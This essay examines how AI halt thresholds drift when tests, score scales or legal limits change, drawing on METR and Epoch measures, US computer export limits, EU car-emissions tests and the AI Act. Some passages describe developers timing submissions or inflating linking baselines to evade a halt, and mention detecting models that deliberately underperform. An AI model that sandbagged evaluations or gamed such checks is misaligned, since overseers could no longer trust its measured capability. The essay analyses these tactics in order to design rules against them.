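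The nine-month delay that the AI Futures Project suggested for models used in AI research also sets a limit that updates automatically. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest permitted model would have less than a fifth of the time horizon of the newest model overall. Nobody can make the nine months pass faster to help a company, but every model eventually becomes old enough to use, however capable it is.

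#### A formula that people read differently

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, contains a threshold based on the speed of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or seem likely to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from automated research and not from extra computing power or other inputs.

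Applying the factor of two takes judgment, because Anthropic has to choose the earlier period, the measure of progress and the likely cause. In early November, the company said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values below and above two, so it is consistent with either view.

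Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If a formula depends on confidential inputs, much of the decision stays with whoever holds them.

The same weakness is more obvious in OpenAI's plan for shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the limits would change as confidence in safety improves and human abilities grow. Neither has an agreed measure, so the developers or some outside body would have to decide each time whether it had risen enough.

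### US export limits on computers

The US government had tried frequently revising a technical threshold long before the Diffusion Rule. During the 1990s it restricted exports of high-performance computers because countries could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996, exporters needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users, in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

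Ordinary business computers soon approached those levels. In July 1999, President Clinton raised both limits and promised to review them every six months.

| Announced | Limit for military users (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian users (MTOPS) | Increase in civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
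| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, and nearly all of the increase came in the last two and a half. The separate, lower limit for military users disappeared during those six years.

Congress had tried to slow such changes. A 1997 law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain performance level to these countries, even if they didn't need a license. The president could raise that notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. The license limits could change faster, and the 28,000 MTOPS limit of August 2000 took effect immediately, according to GAO, the audit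 office of Congress.

A 180-day wait is about as long as the six months between reviews. It gave Congress time to study each notification level, but by the time a level announced in February could take effect in August, the administration was ready to announce its replacement.

#### The auditors' objections

According to GAO's summary of the law, the president's justification had to address how far other countries could supply computers between the old limit and the new one, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. Presidents concentrated on the first of these, foreign supply.

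GAO had found the same imbalance before the six-monthly reviews began. Its report *Export Controls* examined a Stanford University study that had been a key element in the decision to revise the limits. The study concluded that high-performance computers were uncontrollable but lacked the evidence to support this. In a separate review, GAO found that the government had not identified how countries of concern might use the computers for military purposes other than nuclear weapons, or at what performance levels.

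When Clinton raised the limits in July 1999, the auditors could not assess the justification because it relied on the claim that computers below the new levels were "widely available" and "uncontrollable," terms that neither law nor regulation defined. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the auditors again asked for a more thorough analysis, this time of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the administration had predicted large numbers of machines with 32 Intel processors in early 2002. The auditors concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified."

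The administration did have a practical argument for raising the limit. Buyers could link many small computers to match a powerful one, so a limit on single machines was losing its purpose whether or not the president raised it. But fixing that required a different measure, not a higher number, and the argument didn't show that the newly released computers were harmless. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by raising a halt threshold because several companies' models had reached it. Wide availability may make a rule harder to enforce, but it doesn't remove the ability that worried the legislature.

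The six-monthly schedule didn't last, either. After January 2002 the limit stayed at 190,000 MTOPS for four years. In February 2006, GAO reports, the president told Congress that he was replacing the formula for calculating performance with one measured in weighted teraflops. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO again objected that the justification did not fully address what the law required.

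### Who controls the calendar

In the computer case, Congress could demand reasons and delay some changes, but the president chose the limits and the executive branch wrote the justifications. Poor justifications did not stop the increases. The auditors might have had more influence if new limits had required their approval, or had expired unless Congress voted to keep them.

California's legislators kept the final vote, but Newsom changed the agenda by ordering recommendations early and having a different agency prepare them. Becerra will now begin with those proposals, whatever the Department of Technology recommends in its first report. The power to call an early revision is useful when a test fails suddenly, as AISI's cyber range did. But it would also let an official loosen a halt rule just as a favored company was about to trigger it. Drafters could reduce that risk by allowing officials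 to tighten the rule early but loosen it only on the scheduled date.

Developers also have some control, because they know the dates. Suppose a company's new model would score 72% on the current edition of a test and 66% on a harder edition due in three weeks, and a score of 70% or higher triggers the halt. If the company chooses when to submit the model, it can avoid the halt by waiting. If the next edition will be easier, it can submit early. A company that expects a stricter limit in January has a similar reason to finish training in December.

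A legislature can take that choice away by having the regulator set the test date, or by using both editions for several months and halting any model that reaches the threshold on either. The overlap costs money and makes a model just below the limit more likely to trigger a halt by chance. It also gives the regulator a developer's data on its own models before the old edition goes out of use, so officials can see how far the new edition has moved the effective threshold.

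## Converting scores so that the threshold stays put

Officials who know how far a new edition has moved the effective threshold can change the written threshold to cancel the shift. Statisticians call this conversion linking. Exam boards use it so that candidates who get a harder paper don't fail for that reason alone.

### Linking step by step

In the earlier example, a suite has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and a rule halts training at 70%. The publisher then replaces 30 easy tasks with hard ones. The other 70 tasks appear in both editions, so a statistician can use them to connect the two.

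The statistician first estimates each task's difficulty from the results of the models that attempted it. If she does this separately for each edition, the two sets of estimates don't match, because item response theory depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. On the first edition's scale, the easy tasks have a difficulty of 0 and the hard ones 2. If her software sets the new edition's average difficulty to zero, the easy tasks come out at −1.4 and the hard ones at 0.6.

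Nobody altered the 70 shared tasks, so she adds 1.4 to every difficulty in the new edition. That returns the shared tasks to 0 and 2, and it puts the 30 new tasks on the old scale too. She then finds the ability that the old rule implied, which is 1.83, and calculates how a model with that ability would score on the new suite:

0.3 × σ(1.83) + 0.7 × σ(1.83 − 2) = 0.3 × 86% + 0.7 × 46% ≈ 58%

If the legislature lowers the written threshold from 70% to 58%, the rule stops the same models as before. Other thresholds need different adjustments:

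| Threshold on the old suite | Ability it implies | Matching score on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 36% |
| 70% | 1.83 | 58% |
| 90% | 3.38 | 85% |

The two editions differ by 14 points at the first of these thresholds and by only 5 at the last, so a regulator can't convert scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

Linking may not require many shared tasks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this kind of statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen to suit each model as the test went along, were enough to estimate the full score. That reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. The result suggests that a publisher could keep a small, well-chosen set of tasks and replace the rest, although linking two editions is harder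 than estimating a score on an existing test.

If the editions share no tasks, the statistician can run the same models on both. This works better for AI than for people, because a student may learn something between two exams, while a model with fixed weights stays the same.

METR's January 2026 revision provides enough data to try this conversion. METR listed old and new estimates for seven models, though for comparison and not to convert a threshold. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the two nearest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, converts an old limit of 200 minutes to about 262 minutes on the new suite. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, so it would stay below the limit on both suites.

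Other reasonable methods give different thresholds. Fitting a straight line to all seven models, again on a logarithmic scale, gives about 276 minutes, and leaving out the two versions of GPT-4 gives about 250. A model measured at 260 minutes would therefore have to stop if the statistician left out GPT-4, but not if the statistician included it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project suggested as a way to limit the models used in AI research, links whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method, which they developed with researchers from Google DeepMind and with that company's money. They combined the scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. No model has to take every benchmark, because models that took several of them connect the rest.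 The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise from the floor to the ceiling. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once.

These values have no natural unit. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it may revisit those two reference points as it adds models and benchmarks. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score.

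Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, new results for one model can slightly change another model's score. Suppose a model is one raw unit above GPT-5, and the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 2.0 raw units. Each raw unit equals 10 points, so the model scores 160. If new benchmark results widen the estimated gap to 2.1 units, the model's score falls to 159.5. Under a rule that halts training at 160, training could resume even though nobody had changed the model or tested it again. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the estimated difficulties and slopes of the existing benchmarks and scoring every later model against them.

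Two organizations can also apply the same method and get different scores. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the company's model cards. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable to those on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 on the public index and 142.5 on Anthropic's, but o3 scores 147.1 on the public index (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and 149 on Anthropic's. A limit of 148 would therefore have stopped o3 only on Anthropic's version.

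#### The Bayesian version

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI published a new, Bayesian method for the index. A Bayesian model combines the data with starting assumptions about which values are plausible and produces a range of likely scores for each AI model. According to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, a report written with Emilia Álvarez, Epoch AI made the change because the new method has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

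Both would help a regulator. A rule could require a halt once there was, say, a 90% probability that a model had passed the limit, or that it was more capable than a named model that experts already considered dangerous. But the starting assumptions would then affect who had to stop, and a law tied to the current index would include those assumptions even though no one had voted on them.

In the formula above, a model reaches exactly 100% only if its capability is infinite. The analyst therefore has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one, a step known as clipping. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% places a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the new index depends on this choice. This matters for halt rules because the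 most capable models, which the rules are meant for, get perfect scores most often.

#### Uncertainty near the ceiling

Scores just below 100% pose a weaker version of the same problem. The LessWrong forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates, under simplifying assumptions, how precisely a model's index score can be inferred from a single result. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would imply an index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4.

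The difference comes from the S-shaped curve. Its steepness at a score of p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but 0.0475 at 95%. The same small error in the benchmark score therefore produces an error in capability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%. Since September 2024, the leading models have gained about 14 index points a year, so an error of 4 points equals more than three months of progress.

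Combining benchmarks helps only if some of them are hard enough. By April 2026, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version were below the level of its Mythos Preview model, which made that model's score less certain. If a regulator waits until the old test is nearly saturated before introducing a new one, the conversion will depend on the old test's least informative results.

### How METR added longer tasks

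METR can add tasks without this kind of conversion because it places every task on an outside scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A new 60-hour task goes further along that scale than an old 30-hour one. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

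According to the update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America reported that the original measurements showed time horizons doubling about every four months. Models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to appear.

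Placing tasks by human time works only if the times are right. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in its suite, so experts estimated them. For tasks that people attempted, METR normally averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest.

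ErnestScribbler also points out a possible bias that the available data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, they would have finished sooner than a typical specialist, and the times recorded for the longest tasks would be too short. This would understate the time horizons of models that solved those tasks, so a halt rule set at 100 hours would stop them later than its drafters intended, even if METR had timed everyone accurately.

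The open-ended tasks are harder to rate for difficulty. If every model fails a task, as in the exercise of designing evaluations, the results show that it is too hard for all of them but not how hard it is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

### How the scale depends on the statistician

Nguyen and Fithian divide a measure like METR's into three steps. The analyst first estimates each task's difficulty and each model's capability, then estimates how difficulty relates to the time humans take, and finally finds the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Each step requires choices that the data don't fully determine.

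For the second step, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. In their fuller model, the difficulty of a task is:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + individual effect

The curve f is the same for every AI model. The family effect allows for groups of similar tasks that are all harder or easier than their length suggests, and the individual effect does the same for a single task. Both this model and a simpler one with only the flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures.

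The improvement was concentrated among AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, all three methods gave nearly the same curves. Changing the method would therefore have moved a halt threshold of several hours very little, but it could have moved one of ten minutes a lot. This is reassuring for thresholds within the 30 hours that the data cover, but tests of a straight-line model will not reveal whether difficulty levels off or rises steeply beyond that point.

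The analyst must also decide how much each task counts. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a model that can solve one task in a family can often solve others. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The same family would count as 16 if all tasks had equal weight, and as one if all families did. If the 16 tasks were all about finding software flaws, the weighting would affect whether a model good at finding them had to stop.

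Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI has equal units like that, so nobody can say whether one model was a bigger leap than another. This is a serious objection to rules about the speed of progress, such as Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration. It matters less for a halt at a fixed level, because that rule only has to determine whether a model is above or below the threshold. Stretching the scale doesn't change the result, as long as the statistician converts the threshold the same way.

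### When the connection fails

Converting scores between editions requires something common to both, such as models tested on each. Old models become unavailable, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. It ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn. To draw a long-term trend, METR placed its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 next to the new figures without converting them. This "stitched" trend had the same doubling time as before, about 196 days, but it doesn't show what those three models would have scored on the new suite.

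A company that still offers an old model may have altered it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item response theory can help detect when an online service is running a different model than before, and can catch crude attempts to underperform. A regulator that relied on old models for linking would need such checks or its own copies of the weights.

#### Leaked tasks

Shared tasks have the opposite weakness. The longer they stay in use, the more likely they are to end up in training data. Suppose the models in the worked example have memorized enough to make each of the 70 shared tasks half a unit easier. The statistician assumes that those tasks are as hard as ever, so she overestimates both the models' capability and the difficulty of the 30 new tasks by half a unit. Her conversion gives a threshold of 54%, whereas one that allowed for the leak would give 64%.

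The rule would then stop models half a unit less capable than the legislature intended. The 30 new tasks never leaked, but the conversion carries the error over to them. If the leak had affected some shared tasks more than others, she could have noticed that their difficulties had shifted and left them out. But she can't distinguish an equal shift in all 70 from a real improvement in the models.

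#### A different ability

No conversion can work for every model if the new edition measures something different from the old one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain most of the variation on their safety benchmarks: how strictly models refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A model can score high on one factor and low on another, and a single number doesn't show this difference.

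A similar problem arises when analysts convert the Epoch index into hours. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam found that the converted estimates were far longer than OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI use on their own research. The gap with OpenAI's figures also widened between June and October. Benchmark tasks and everyday research may require different abilities. If so, a correction that fits one month's models will be wrong for later ones.

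A regulator can check whether the conversion depends on the choice of models by calculating it twice, with different groups of models. If models specialized for coding give a new threshold of 52% and general-purpose models give 63%, their average would be too strict for one group and too lenient for the other. In that case, the legislature would do better to treat the new edition as a new rule and debate its threshold from the beginning.

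### Europe's change of car test

The European Union had to convert a threshold when it replaced its laboratory test for cars. EU law set an average target of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometer for new cars, with full effect from 2021. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay €95 per excess gram for each new car registered. For a company with a million new cars, each excess gram cost €95 million.

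The target relied on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a short test with gentle acceleration that was little like real driving. From September 2017, the EU phased in the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and accounts for optional equipment. The same car usually emits more CO2 in the new test, so keeping the target at 95 would have made the law much stricter. EU law required the Commission to convert the targets so that they stayed comparably strict.

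The Commission linked the tests by getting two results for the same cars. Manufacturers tested each type of car under WLTP, and a program called CO2MPAS, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, simulated what it would have emitted under NEDC. The manufacturer also declared its own NEDC figure. Authorities could accept that figure if the simulated result was no more than 4% higher, and a larger gap could lead to a physical test. Each manufacturer's results for 2020 then determined its converted target, before a further adjustment for weight:

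WLTP target = average WLTP emissions in 2020 × (NEDC target ÷ average NEDC emissions in 2020)

If a manufacturer had an NEDC target of 95 grams and averaged 100 under NEDC and 120 under WLTP, its new WLTP target was 114. It had to cut emissions by 5% on either test.

#### The inflated baseline

The formula gave manufacturers a reason to report high WLTP emissions. In November 2017, the Commission had proposed that average emissions fall by 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030, both measured from a 2021 starting point set by the conversion. Higher WLTP figures in 2020 would raise that starting point and make the later targets easier to meet.

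In July 2018, the Commission told the European Parliament and national governments that manufacturers seemed to be taking advantage of this. In the 114 sets of test data its researchers examined, manufacturers declared WLTP emissions that were on average 4.5% higher than the ones they had measured, and in some cases 13% higher. The researchers also found tests run with the system that stops the engine at red lights switched off, or with the battery partly drained at the start, both of which raise emissions.

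Declaring a higher figure than the measured one did not necessarily break the rules, which were written to stop manufacturers from declaring too little. The EU responded by requiring manufacturers to report their measured values too, and it used those to calculate a starting point of 110.1 grams, which made the 2025 target 93.6. If the whole industry had inflated its figures by 4.5% and the EU had used them, the target would have been about 97.8. The extra 4.2 grams would have saved about €400 million a year for a company that sold a million cars and was that far over its target.

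AI developers could exploit a conversion in the same way. In the worked example, suppose a developer runs the linking models itself and, on the new suite only, gives them a better scaffold that adds 0.6 units of ability. A model at the old effective threshold then scores 70% on both suites, and the statistician concludes that the threshold should stay at 70% instead of falling to 58%. The developer can then test its next model with the ordinary scaffold and train that model well past the level at which the old rule would have stopped it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to run the linking tests itself under identical conditions, preferably on models from several companies.

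### What the statistician decides

With a sound conversion, the publisher of a test can no longer loosen a halt rule by adding harder tasks, because the written threshold falls to match. A developer also gains little by lobbying for a harder edition. The publisher is free to maintain the test for technical reasons, as it usually wants to do.

The statistician now makes many of the choices that the publisher used to make, including which shared tasks and models to use, what shape the curve takes, how much weight each task gets and how to treat perfect scores. In the METR example, reasonable choices put the converted limit anywhere from 250 to 276 minutes. That range is narrower than most of METR's own confidence intervals, but it is wide enough to affect whether a particular company has to stop.

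A legislature can limit this discretion by requiring the statistician to publish her method before anyone knows how the newest models score, and to release the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The legislature can also decide in advance what happens when some plausible conversions put a model over the threshold and others put it under, for instance by applying the strictest one.

The person converting the scores should not be asked to decide whether the old level of ability is still the right place to stop. Linking the new test to the old one reproduces the old threshold, including any mistake the drafters made when they chose it. If a legislature set its limit at 70% on a test of attacking undefended networks and now fears attacks on defended ones, an accurate conversion to 58% on the new test keeps the limit in the wrong place.

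## The European Commission's power to amend AI Act thresholds

Score conversion keeps a limit at the level its drafters chose, so someone else has to decide whether that level is still right. The EU's legislators gave that decision to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, for one threshold in the AI Act, 10^25 training operations.

The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering, but crossing this threshold doesn't halt anything. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures require separate decisions, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*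 describes technical talks with developers as the first tool of choice.

The AI Act specifies who may change the threshold, by what procedure, and who may object. Drafters could copy these provisions for a halt trigger.

### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers and officials assess high-impact capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

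A developer can dispute that presumption through the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that one will. In the same notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission explains in its published answers to common questions that a developer can offer evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safety measures generally don't help its case, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

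Under Article 51(3), as published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art." The Commission uses delegated acts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law under powers given in that law. The word "shall" makes revision a duty, but the Commission judges when it is necessary.

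Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. More efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more developers reach 10^25 floating-point operations with models well behind the leaders.

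The choice depends on the threshold's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces the legislators' explanation, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under this relative standard, a model that qualified in 2024 may fall short in 2026 even though it is no less able to cause harm, and its developer then has a better argument for escaping the duties.

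A halt trigger would need a different instruction. An official required to keep the limit in line with the state of the art would keep raising it, much as American presidents kept raising the export limits on computers.

#### Benchmarks and designation

The power to supplement benchmarks would allow the Commission to write a test into the law. Article 51 doesn't name one at present.

If a delegated act named the Epoch Capabilities Index without fixing a version, Epoch AI would control who had extra duties, and the act might be unlawful. In its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice ruled that a European institution could not hand wide discretionary powers to private bodies. The Commission could avoid the problem by naming one version, but it would then need another delegated act for each new version it wanted to use.

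The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which the law presumes is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Article 52(4) lets the Commission update these criteria by delegated act as well.

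A fixed threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it. The Commission could designate such a model individually, without lowering the threshold for everyone. The developer would then have to wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and would need to give new reasons. A halt trigger with a similar provision would catch more dangerous models, but it would not be automatic for the models added this way.

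### From draft to entry into force

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* page reproduces Article 97, under which the Commission holds the power for five years from August 1, 2024. The power is then extended for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

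This year's amendments to the AI Act did not alter the conditions for changing the compute threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from July 27. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists more than 40 amendments, none of them to Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. The regulation replaced three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add two unrelated powers.

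The Commission has not yet taken an Article 51(3) amendment through the procedure, so the dates below are hypothetical. Suppose that on January 11, 2027, the Commission finishes a draft that raises the threshold to 10^26.

| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on the draft | Usually 4 weeks | February 8 |
| Consultation of national experts, revision and adoption | No set length; 5 weeks assumed | March 15 |
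| Parliament and Council may object | 3 months | June 15 |
| Extension, if either requests it | 3 more months | September 15 |
| Publication and entry into force | About 1 month | Mid-July, or mid-October with the extension |

The new threshold would apply about six months after the draft, or nine with an extension. The act could take effect sooner if Parliament and the Council both told the Commission early that they would not object. At the fastest rate considered earlier, models' time horizons could more than triple in six months.

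The work before the draft could take longer than all of this. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated outside experts studying how to classify general-purpose models. In October 2025 it published six of their studies, including one on compute thresholds and another on identifying high-impact capabilities.

A delegated act isn't always much faster than ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. That was unusually quick for the EU (the AI Act took more than three years), but governments and Parliament had a deadline to meet. Under similar pressure, they could probably change a single threshold in about the time a contested delegated act would take.

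### Whether a threshold is an essential element

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can empower the Commission to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential ones themselves. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice explained that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as how to weigh conflicting interests.

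There is a good argument that the 10^25 threshold is non-essential. The legislators made the main political choice when they decided that developers of the most capable models must manage systemic risks. The threshold is a rough way to identify those models, developers can rebut the presumption it creates, and Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold." The legislators also expressly delegated the power to amend it. This delegation would not bind a court, because the treaty ranks above the Act, but it is strong evidence of which choices they considered important.

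The argument is weaker for a halt trigger. Crossing 10^25 FLOP obliges a company to do more safety work, whereas crossing a halt threshold would force it to stop training. Lowering that threshold could cost one developer billions of euros and protect its rivals, while raising it could expose the public to a model that the old limit would have stopped. A court could reasonably regard either change as a political choice.

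#### The diesel cases

A dispute over diesel cars concerned how far the Commission can go when it controls a test but not the limit. EU legislators had set a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer for new diesel cars. Many cars met it in the laboratory but emitted several times as much on the road. The Commission therefore added a road test, in which portable equipment measures a car's exhaust during normal driving.

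Road measurements are less precise than laboratory ones, and manufacturers wanted time to redesign their cars. In 2016 the Commission adopted "conformity factors," by which testers multiplied the limit for the road test:

permitted road emissions = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The legal limit was still 80 milligrams, but from September 2017 a factor of 2.1 allowed new types of car to emit 168. The factor was due to fall to 1.5 in 2020, which would allow 120.

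Parliament could have blocked the measure with a majority of all 751 members, or 376 votes. In February 2016, 317 members voted to reject it, 323 voted against rejection and 61 abstained.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to reduce air pollution, then sued, arguing that the Commission had no right to let cars exceed the limit. In December 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed. It ruled that cars had to meet the 80-milligram limit in real driving, so the factors had in effect changed the limit. Only the legislators could do that, because the limit was an essential element of the law. The court annulled the factors but left them in place for up to a year so that the EU could replace them.

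The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed, and the factors stayed in force during the appeal. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment. It ruled that the cities had no right to bring the case because the measure did not directly affect their legal position, since they could still restrict traffic. The court did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

The Commission had a reasonable policy defense. Before the road test, a car could pass in the laboratory and emit far more than 168 milligrams on the road, so even a factor of 2.1 was an improvement. The Commission also lowered the second factor to 1.43 and later to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams. The General Court objected that the Commission had exceeded its authority. The legislators had let it design the test, and it had used that power to change the result a car needed to pass.

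#### What the cases mean for a halt score

Unlike the diesel law, the AI Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold. The General Court's reasoning would therefore not prevent the Commission from replacing 10^25 with 10^26 by delegated act.

This would matter more for a law that fixed a score but let an agency choose the test. If the agency adopted a harder test without lowering the written threshold, a court following the 2018 reasoning could find that the agency had changed the limit without authority. The agency would have a better defense if the law allowed it to convert the score and it had published the evidence for the conversion.

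Under the 2022 judgment, a developer challenging a stricter test that forced it to stop training could probably show that the change affected it directly, but a city or safety organization challenging a looser test probably couldn't. EU governments, the Parliament and the Council can sue without meeting this condition, but they might already have chosen not to object to the change. Drafters who want a court to hear complaints about loosening as well as tightening would have to find a body with the right to sue and an interest in doing so.

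### Two years without an amendment

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and no later amendment is known.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to inform national governments of its plans that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and did so, leaving the threshold unchanged in the Digital Omnibus.

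By February 2026 the Commission's intentions were less clear. An internal document on priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the Act included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the criteria for designating models below the threshold were among the items the Commission had given lower priority, as both that article and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported. In April the Commission had still not committed to a new number, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

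People who call the threshold outdated want different changes. France and Germany consider 10^25 too low for Europe, while Anthropic has been urging American lawmakers to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Both positions can make sense because the European threshold determines whether companies with models behind the frontier have extra duties, while the higher American threshold leaves out some models at the frontier.

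#### How an unchanged number covers more models

The first model above 10^25 operations was GPT-4, released in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would have passed it by the end of 2028.

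The arithmetic shows why. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training program might use 40% of that. The time needed to reach the threshold is:

days = 10^25 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

A company with 1,000 H100 chips would need about 289 days to reach the threshold, and a large developer with 100,000 would need about three. If each chip were four times as fast, the company with 1,000 would need 72 days. As chips get faster, reaching the threshold goes from an exceptional effort to an ordinary project for a medium-sized company, even if the law doesn't change.

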